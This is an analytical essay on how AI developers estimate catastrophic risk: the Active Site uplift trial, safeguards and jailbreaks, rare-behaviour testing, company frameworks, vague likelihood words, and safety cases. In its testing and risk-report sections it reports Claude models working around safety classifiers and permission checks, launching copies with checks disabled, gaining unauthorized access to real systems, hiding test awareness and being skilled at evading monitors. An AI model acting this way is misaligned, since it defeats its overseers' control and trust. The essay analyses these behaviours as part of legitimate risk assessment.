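The largest trial of physical laboratory work is still the one with 153 novices whose success forecasters had overestimated. The nonprofit Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that model the steps of making a virus. They worked with a harmless virus, and the AI models didn't have their usual safety filters.

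Only four of 77 people in the AI group and five of 76 in the internet group completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The planners had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

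Other results favored AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the step. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate for the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95 percent range from 0.69 to 2.35. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

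In the invented example of 20 groups with a 0.6 percent yearly chance of a qualifying attack, a multiplier of 1.32 would raise the chance to about 0.8 percent, and the ends of the range would give about 0.4 and 1.4 percent. So even with the largest trial of its kind, a developer cannot tell whether mid-2025 models lowered the risk or more than doubled it, before considering other sources of uncertainty.

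Many people took the result as evidence that laboratory skill was the obstacle, since AI can describe a technique but can't practice it for anyone. Both groups had also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fit this explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found another explanation for part of the result. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do on a computer, before assembling them by hand.

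The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those produced the correct result. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), compared with the 21 percent (12 of 56) implied by the original count. The AI models often gave incorrect advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. It's reasonable to expect a larger effect if the trial were repeated with current models, but the old data don't show how large it would be.

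It is unclear whether trials like this overstate or understate the danger. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which real attackers would have to obtain. It also broke the work into separate tasks, so participants never had to complete the whole process. But they could work only during the sessions and had four hours of training in using AI, and many didn't use it well. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine.

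Experts as well as novices might attempt an attack. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighboring fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge, while specialists are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Specialists start with a higher chance of success, so even a modest multiplier could matter more for them. If AI raised a specialist's chance from 10 to 15 percent, it would add 5 percentage points, whereas tripling a novice's chance from 0.1 to 0.3 percent would add 0.2.

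### Why the comparison group should have only the internet

To rely on the state laws' exclusion for public information, a developer has to compare its model with public sources other than foundation models. Active Site's control group came close to that baseline. Its members could use search engines, textbooks, databases and videos, but the researchers blocked AI models, including AI summaries in search results.

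Comparing people who use the model with people who have no internet access would overstate the model's contribution, because it would include information available from public sources. Comparing them with people who use another AI model could understate it. If Beam and Kimi K3 both greatly improved novices' plans, the Beam trial could find no difference between the two groups, even though both models gave help that no public source provides. Such a result wouldn't show that the exclusion applies.

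Even an internet-only control group doesn't fit the exclusion perfectly. The legal question is whether the information is publicly available, while the control group shows what novices manage to find and use. If a model helps someone find a public document faster, the benefit counts as uplift in the trial, but the exclusion may cover it. One way to separate the two would be to give the control group the relevant documents, as Zhang and colleagues did in one task where novices received the published paper behind the problem. They warn that this probably reduced the measured effect, but it may be the better comparison for a developer applying the exclusion, because the remaining difference comes from what the model adds to the document.

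### Safeguards and the people who try to get past them

All these trials measure what a model can do for someone who has full use of it. To estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, a developer also needs to know what share of attackers would get that help. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed from mid-2025 models, despite the safeguards. They were answering test questions rather than planning attacks, but the figure is some evidence that the safeguards of the time were weak.

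Newer models have stronger safeguards. Claude Fable 5 has classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When a classifier detects one in Anthropic's own apps, an older, less capable Claude model takes over. The UK's AI Security Institute, participants in a reward program and Anthropic's own staff tried to break the cyber safeguards, and the company concluded in June that this was extremely difficult but not impossible. In September, it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for Fable 5.1.

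Testers often report how many harmful requests get past the safeguards, which isn't the same as how many attackers do. If each try has an independent 1 percent chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. But building a weapon takes many answers over weeks or months, and repeated attempts give the company more opportunities to notice and close the account. A test would therefore measure the risk better if it gave testers a whole project and counted how many got enough help to finish it.

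Attackers can also avoid the safeguards by stealing the model, a risk that testing the classifiers would not reveal. In June, Anthropic thought that a sophisticated, well-funded state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards if it made a determined attempt.

Anthropic added that it didn't believe such states were prioritizing the attempt. This judgment about the number of attackers has to come from threat intelligence, which is information about what real attackers are doing and planning. Developers also watch for misuse of models they have already released. If requests for help with cyberattacks rose, they would have reason to raise their estimate of the number of attempts with the next model. But this record leaves out people who use other companies' models, people who go undetected, and people who would try for the first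 time because the new model made success look possible. The last group may matter most, but developers can't count it before release because it doesn't exist yet.

### Rare behavior and the rule of three

Behavioral tests put a model in staged situations and record whether it exceeds its instructions, for example by turning off a monitor or using a password it shouldn't have. The more trials the model completes without doing so, the more reassuring the result.

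If the model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, independently, the chance of no misbehavior in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. For large n, that value is about 3 divided by n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At this confidence level, 300 clean trials rule out only rates above about 1 percent. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean trials, and for 1 in a million, about 3 million.

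The trials have to be independent and representative of real use. If a developer runs 30 situations ten times each, and the model always behaves the same way in the same situation, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 30. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

Even 30,000 trials without a failure would put an upper bound only on the failure rate per task, whereas the legal question concerns the chance of a catastrophe. If people gave the model 10 million similar tasks in a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 1,000 failures, nearly all of which might be harmless. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, the developer would also need to know what fraction of failures could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which the trials don't measure.

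Monitoring a model's use inside the company can catch behavior that tests miss. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rarely launched copies of itself with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, and the model appeared to be trying to finish users' tasks rather than pursuing a goal of its own. A test with 300 trials would have had at most a 3 percent chance of catching behavior that rare. Internal use provides a much larger sample before release, although employees may use the model differently from the public.

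More trials don't help if the model can recognize a test. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of awareness that it was being evaluated and didn't always mention this in its written reasoning. The rule of three assumes that a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test. If it behaves better when it does, even 30,000 clean trials provide little evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real.

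A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no cases of this when monitoring Mythos 5.1. But the company also found that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

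### How many people a success would harm

Almost none of this evidence helps estimate the size of an attack. Active Site counted a laboratory task as a success if the participant produced enough of a harmless virus, which does not indicate how many people a dangerous one would infect. A cyber test can show that a model found a flaw in a program, but the damage depends on who uses the program and how quickly they repair it.

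Expert ratings come closest to an estimate of the risk. In September, specialists worked with Mythos 5.1 to develop catastrophic scenarios and rated most of them feasible. They also found that some of the model's dose and yield figures were guesses, and that its output contained errors of a factor of ten or more and tended to overstate what a design could do. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't test the biological designs from its evaluations in practice before launch, so it couldn't directly assess whether they would work.

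Developers have good reasons not to test how many casualties an attack would cause, so they have to estimate the likely number from past attacks, disease models and expert judgment. Most of that work doesn't depend on the new AI model. The model could still change the number, for instance by helping an attacker choose a more harmful method. If it doubled the share of successful attacks that cross the harm threshold, it would roughly double the risk, and no standard test would detect the change.

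### Ruling out and ranking

Tests can still rule out particular pathways. An attack usually requires several steps, and if an attacker can't complete one of them alone or with the model's help, the model adds almost nothing to the risk from that pathway. The September ratings support this argument for new biological weapons, because reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced novel ideas, and none rated it as equal to a world-leading expert. The ratings are less useful for known weapons, which don't require new ideas. Such conclusions also become outdated. In mid-2025, a developer could reasonably have cited the bad advice about DNA pieces to support one, but not a year later.

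Comparing two models is easier than measuring the risk from either one, because many of the unknowns are the same for both. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, randomly assigned people to speed up a piece of AI training software with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold improvement. The task wasn't dangerous, but the same design would work for tasks that more closely resemble an attack.

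Laboratory trials are too slow to run for every release. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. In the METR post, one of the trial's researchers proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. The proposal depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release, so it wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

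Between trials, a developer can argue that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one it has already assessed. The argument is sound if the new model does no better on any relevant test and the number of likely attackers hasn't grown. It is weaker when each model is slightly better than the last. If six successive releases each raised an attacker's chance of success by 20 percent, the chance would roughly triple, although no single comparison would have looked alarming.

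## How developers make the judgment in practice

Pre-release tests mostly measure what a model can do, and the large developers have built their release decisions around those capabilities. A company names a harm it wants to prevent, picks a capability threshold as a proxy for it, and tests each new model against that threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule that out, the company adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

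According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic concluded in an April 2026 system card that its model had probably crossed the threshold for helping people make known chemical or biological weapons. The company described its safeguards, including classifiers, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the model. It then called the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

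Crossing a threshold doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. Companies consider that only at the last step, when they judge the remaining risk, and they explain that step least. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded published frameworks, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

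### The harms that companies name

Anthropic has one document for complying with SB 53 and another for its own voluntary policy. It published the first, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons named in the statute, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and it sets capability tiers for evaluating models. The voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is older and now in version 3.4. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and Anthropic states in a footnote that it isn't using SB 53's definition.

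The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred world-leading specialists.

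OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet the California law and the European code. Its list of risks includes incidents with more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage. That wording omits serious injuries, which count toward the legal threshold, but the list isn't exhaustive, so OpenAI could still count them.

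Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the twelve companies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policy versions described here date from 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, sets "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if the help it gives to people with low to medium resources would produce additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm combines the probability of harm with its size, so this level is closer to a risk estimate than most thresholds are. But the framework gives no figure for either the probability or the size.

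Meta's Frontier AI Framework begins with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. Meta then assesses whether a model would uniquely enable one of them. If it would, and Meta can't reduce the risk, the company stops development. One of the framework's outcomes is widespread economic damage from fraud, which the state laws would probably not count because it would consist of many separate thefts.

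xAI's Risk Management Framework names a harm of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which is close to the threshold in New York's original bill. It also contains numerical acceptance criteria. Before release, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, and it must be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK. Neither number is a probability of catastrophe, and a rate per request understates what a persistent attacker could get. Publishing numbers hasn't earned xAI a good reputation for safety either: Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it a failing grade.

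| Document | Harm it names | Example of a threshold | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Existential threats; destabilization of global systems | Model replaces scarce experts in developing new weapons | COVID-19 as a measure of harm |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries; hundreds of billions of dollars | Model gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | The size of the harm |
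| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Includes more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion from one incident | The same | The size of the harm |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Harm "at severe scale" | Model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm | None for the harm |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | A list of catastrophic outcomes | Model uniquely enables one of them | None for the harm |
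| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | Model answers too many restricted requests | Harm, answer rate and dishonesty rate |

None of these documents states how likely the harm has to be before the company would refuse to release a model.

### The gap between company definitions and the law

OpenAI's own definition of severe harm starts at about 40 times the states' casualty threshold and 200 times their damage threshold, if "thousands" means at least 2,000 casualties and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. OpenAI's legal framework adopts the states' lower harm figures but keeps the company's capability thresholds. The legal framework's Tiers 2 and 3 for biology and cyber closely match the "High" and "Critical" levels in the Preparedness Framework.

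For biology this probably makes little difference. A model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent has crossed the threshold whether the novice kills 60 people or 6,000. The gap matters more for cyberattacks. A model can give material help with known attack methods and with campaigns against several organizations and still be in Tier 1, the lowest tier. The WannaCry worm, which did about $1 billion in damage, spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. If a Tier 1 model carried out a similar attack without meaningful human oversight, the attack could cross the legal threshold even though the model had not crossed OpenAI's threshold for substantial uplift.

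Anthropic rates catastrophic risk in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it uses that policy's definition of "catastrophic", which concerns the destabilization of global systems. An attack that killed 60 people would meet California's threshold for a catastrophe but would hardly destabilize global systems. Smaller attacks are generally easier to carry out than larger ones, so the chance of crossing the states' threshold may be much higher than the chance Anthropic rates.

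The Risk Reports also do not rate cyberattacks separately, although the statute includes cyberattacks as one of the routes to catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice. The argument about severity is much weaker under the states' lower threshold.

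### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

A threshold should settle in advance what a company will do, but the company can change it as its models approach it, as Anthropic did with CB-2. The earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In May 2026, Anthropic narrowed the capability criterion, so that a model now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and lowered the required harm to the level of COVID-19. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its models may significantly help the relevant threat actors but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold.

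Anthropic (2026) says the new wording better tracks the danger that concerns it. That may be true, since early thresholds were guesses about abilities no model had yet shown. Mowshowitz considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. He also wants companies to honor a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to discount it. His objection is persuasive about when to change a threshold. A company that thinks its threshold is wrong can rewrite it well before a model comes close, when the new wording doesn't decide whether a finished product needs more safeguards.

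OpenAI faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. Its Preparedness Framework required it to halt development of any model with "Critical" cyber ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that level of ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that the company also overhauled its controls and called its original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

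The threshold for cyberattacks delayed a valuable product, so these thresholds are more than public relations. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, also testified that the committee formally requested delays to models twice. His testimony is quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's nonprofit duties. Neither the thresholds nor his testimony shows what probability of harm would have been low enough for release.

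Once safeguards are in place, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends whether to treat the remaining risk as acceptable. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. The Frontier Governance Framework requires the remaining risk to be within "acceptable levels" but doesn't define them. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. These practices add a safety margin to estimates of a model's ability, but not to estimates of the number of attackers or the size of an attack.

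At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing its models' risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if a careful company paused alone, it might leave AI development to careless ones. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must now also approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

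Weighing risks against benefits is a reasonable way to make most decisions, but it makes the missing probability estimate more important. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a pandemic might be worth accepting for a model that speeds up medical research, but a 1 in 100 chance probably would not be.

### The survey behind a "very low" rating

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, covered automated research. If a model could do the work of AI researchers, AI might improve so quickly that other dangers arrived before anyone had prepared for them. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. The model had already reached the ceiling of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so this conclusion rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

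METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey's most important question, which was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50 percent chance. An employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 1 in 1,000.

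Eleven of the 16 chose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted the other five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15 of 16. METR called this a significant problem in its original review, then dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It had a milder concern about the contact itself, because employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, and Anthropic had approached only those whose answers implied more risk.

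METR also found a gap in the reasoning, because ruling out full automation of research doesn't rule out the danger. AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers entirely, for example by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The state laws require a summary on launch day, when a developer can't yet cite months of public use. METR recommended that future surveys offer an answer such as "Very unlikely (<1% chance)" or let employees write in any percentage. Either change would take Anthropic almost no effort, but the survey would still measure opinions about ability rather than the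 chance of a catastrophe.

### The August 2026 ratings

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, covers the period up to July 15. Two of its four ratings were worse than in February, but none was above "low", as the technology blog ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic was also less confident about automated research because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

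**Chemical and biological weapons.** From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use turned off the blocking and logging, so nobody was reviewing the traffic. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers that the CB-1 threshold covers.

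Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Employees read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. That seems fair, although the check would have missed anything the model failed to flag.

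Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". It hadn't considered the contractor platforms in the February report, and it now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely. An estimate covers only the scenarios its analysts thought to include, so a numerical estimate published in February would have been wrong too. But a list of the places where Anthropic assumed its classifiers were running might have prompted someone to check the contractor platforms.

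Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, meaning harmful actions by the models themselves, from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. In three of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In another, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet.

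The report's case for a low risk depends partly on detection. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to make several attempts before it caused a catastrophe, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one. The incidents weaken this argument. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, notes that the earliest one went undetected for about three months. Anthropic did not begin reviewing its test records until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents occurred in tests, some in another company's environment, so they may reveal little about how well Anthropic monitors its own internal systems. They still show that serious actions by its models can go unnoticed by the company for months.

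Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Lower certainty can justify a higher rating. Suppose a developer is 95 percent confident in an argument that puts the yearly risk at 0.01 percent, and thinks the risk would be 1 percent if the argument were wrong. Its overall estimate is about 0.06 percent. If its confidence falls to 80 percent, the estimate rises to about 0.2 percent, although the argument hasn't changed.

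Claude Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the report, with access to internal messages and documents, and Anthropic published the review. The review describes the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Readers can't tell whether they disagreed about the probability of a catastrophe or only about which word to use for it.

### Whether "low" has a number

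Anthropic's website describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk". The August report does contain something like a formula, which Mowshowitz goes through claim by claim. It defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards don't prevent. It then splits most of that total into three types of misalignment: the known kind; an unknown kind that affects a model's behavior in a wide range of situations; and an unknown kind that appears only in particular contexts. For each type:

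risk = p × h × u

Here p is the probability that the misalignment exists, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic fills in the formula with words. For example, it judges unknown misalignment across many situations "very unlikely" and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm. Neither Mowshowitz's close reading nor the press coverage mentions a numerical range for "low" or "very low". The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't include a scale for these words in its list of what a Risk Report must contain.

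Multiplying probabilities stated in words doesn't give a definite result. One reader might take a "low" chance of harm before safeguards to mean 10 percent, and assume that safeguards "likely" to work would stop it 70 percent of the time, which leaves a 3 percent risk. Another might take the same words to mean 1 percent and 95 percent, which leaves 0.05 percent. Both readings are consistent with the report, but the first gives a risk 60 times as high as the second.

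Verbal risk ratings are also hard to add up. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Mowshowitz notes that the total therefore can't be lower than "low", whatever the other risks add up to. If Anthropic had used numbers, it would have noticed immediately that this one risk was larger than the total it thought its arguments supported.

### The trouble with likelihood words

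The wording of a risk rating can also change when others repeat it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 used nearly the same phrase in February 2026. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported the rating as "low, but not negligible", leaving out "very".

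Anthropic made the same mistake in June 2026. The summary of its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described alignment risk as "low", while the body described it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on June 25. Seven weeks later it raised the official rating itself to "low", and the September system card for its next models kept that rating.

To avoid this, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, requires its authors to use certain likelihood words only for fixed probability ranges. "Likely" means at least 66 percent, "unlikely" at most 33 percent, "very unlikely" at most 10 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1 percent. Two authors who write "very unlikely" therefore commit to the same upper limit.

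The scheme works less well if readers have to remember the ranges. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues tested it on people in 24 countries. Readers' interpretations were closer to the intended meanings when the numerical range appeared next to the word. A system card could write, for instance, "very low (less than 0.1 percent a year)".

AI developers couldn't adopt the IPCC's ranges unchanged, because the lowest one is too wide for catastrophes. Yearly risks of 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000,000 would both be "exceptionally unlikely". A useful scale for AI would need several bands below 1 percent, perhaps one for each factor of ten. It would also have to specify the event and the period, since "low" could describe the risk from one model over a year or from a whole company over a decade.

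The IPCC reports confidence separately from likelihood. Confidence depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Anthropic's August rating combined the two, so people could read the change from "very low" to "low" as a sign that the models had become more dangerous. With separate scales, the company could have written that the risk was still very low but that it now had less confidence in this. Or it could have given a higher probability and explained how much of the increase came from doubt about its own arguments, which would have meant something different to a regulator.

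### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has adopted a different way of presenting its judgments, using safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes the use of safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release.

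For a new model, the main claim might be that it won't make a biological attack significantly more likely. The developer would support this with narrower claims, for example that novices can't complete a certain step even with the model's help, that classifiers stop nearly all requests about another step, and that monitoring would identify a persistent attacker within a few days. A reviewer can then challenge the evidence for any of these claims. This structure is more informative than a list of test scores with a rating at the end, because it shows why the developer thinks the scores support the rating.

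Anthropic's August report has a similar structure for misalignment, and it shows how such an argument can fail. Its most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight without leaving signs. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is wrong, many of the others fail too. The report's eight claims therefore provide much less assurance than eight independent claims would.

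A safety case also doesn't settle how safe a model must be before release. Its main claim has to include some standard, and a phrase like "significantly more likely" is as vague as "low". OpenAI could instead give a number, or at least a range, and use the rest of the argument to show where it came from. Without one, reviewers can agree that every step is sound and still disagree about whether to release the model.

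### Why developers prefer words

Companies have a serious argument for avoiding numbers, because a precise probability based on uncertain, subjective judgments could mislead people. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough, so it asks for strong arguments instead of fixed measurements. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes the company as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons, though the company keeps a list of specific abilities that it shares with selected organizations. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

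OpenAI's position is less clear. Its Frontier Governance Framework states that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It adds that the company makes these estimates "where appropriate and practicable" using risk tiers, which describe what a model can do. A tier can be evidence for the probability of harm, but it isn't an estimate of that probability. Two models in the same tier could have very different chances of contributing to an attack if one were available to anyone and the other only to a few hundred vetted researchers.

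Capability thresholds are easier to check than probabilities. Employees can test whether a model guides a novice through a procedure, and outsiders can repeat the test, whereas nobody can directly observe a 1 in 10,000 chance. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 analysis by a policy institute, describes how even a precise threshold can be difficult to translate into a risk to society. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds at the time was passing at least half of a set of tasks, with a success rate of at least 10 percent on each.

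Uncertainty is a good reason not to publish a single figure for a risk, but a much weaker reason not to publish a range. If a company thinks a yearly risk is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500, it can publish that range and readers will see how uncertain the estimate is, whereas calling the risk "low" hides the uncertainty.

Anthropic also can't consistently say the risk is too uncertain for rough numbers while distinguishing "low" from "very low". Its senior staff thought the difference was important enough to argue about. If they could tell which word applied, they must have had some idea of how the two differed, even if only that "low" meant several times more risk than "very low". Anthropic could publish that idea without new science.

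For biological attacks, the excuse is weaker still, because outside researchers have published estimates with wide ranges, and a company knows more than they do about its own model and safeguards. The excuse is stronger for misalignment, since nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from behavior that no test has found. A developer could still state an upper limit that it would be surprised to see the risk exceed. If Anthropic wrote that it was confident the yearly risk from misalignment was below 1 in 100 but not that it was below 1 in 1,000, readers would learn more than they do from the word "low".

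Companies may also have unstated reasons for not publishing numerical risk estimates, such as the legal risk of putting a number in writing and the fear of looking more dangerous than a competitor that describes its risks only in words. Each company therefore has reason to wait until the others publish numbers too.

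## Whether the law should state an acceptable probability

If no company wants to be the first to publish a number, a law could require all of them to publish one. The law could also set a maximum probability and forbid the release of any model whose risk exceeds it. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors, rockets and chemical plants already use numerical limits for rare disasters, although most of these limits have less legal force than is commonly assumed.

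### Limits in other industries

The best-known limit, from aviation, is that a system failure that would normally destroy an airliner should have a probability of about 1 in a billion per flight hour, or less. An appendix to the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how British officials arrived at this figure for the Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all such failures together. Checking every possible failure against a shared total was impractical, so the officials assumed that an airliner had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, which is 1 in a billion.

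The circular that gives the figure is voluntary guidance, although Murray and colleagues describe the figure as something the FAA mandates. The binding rule requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" and prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause one. A calculated probability of 1 in a billion isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA also doesn't ask for a probability where it can't get a believable one. It considers the odds of mistakes by pilots and mechanics infeasible to calculate. For some evacuation equipment, too many different events can lead to an evacuation, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

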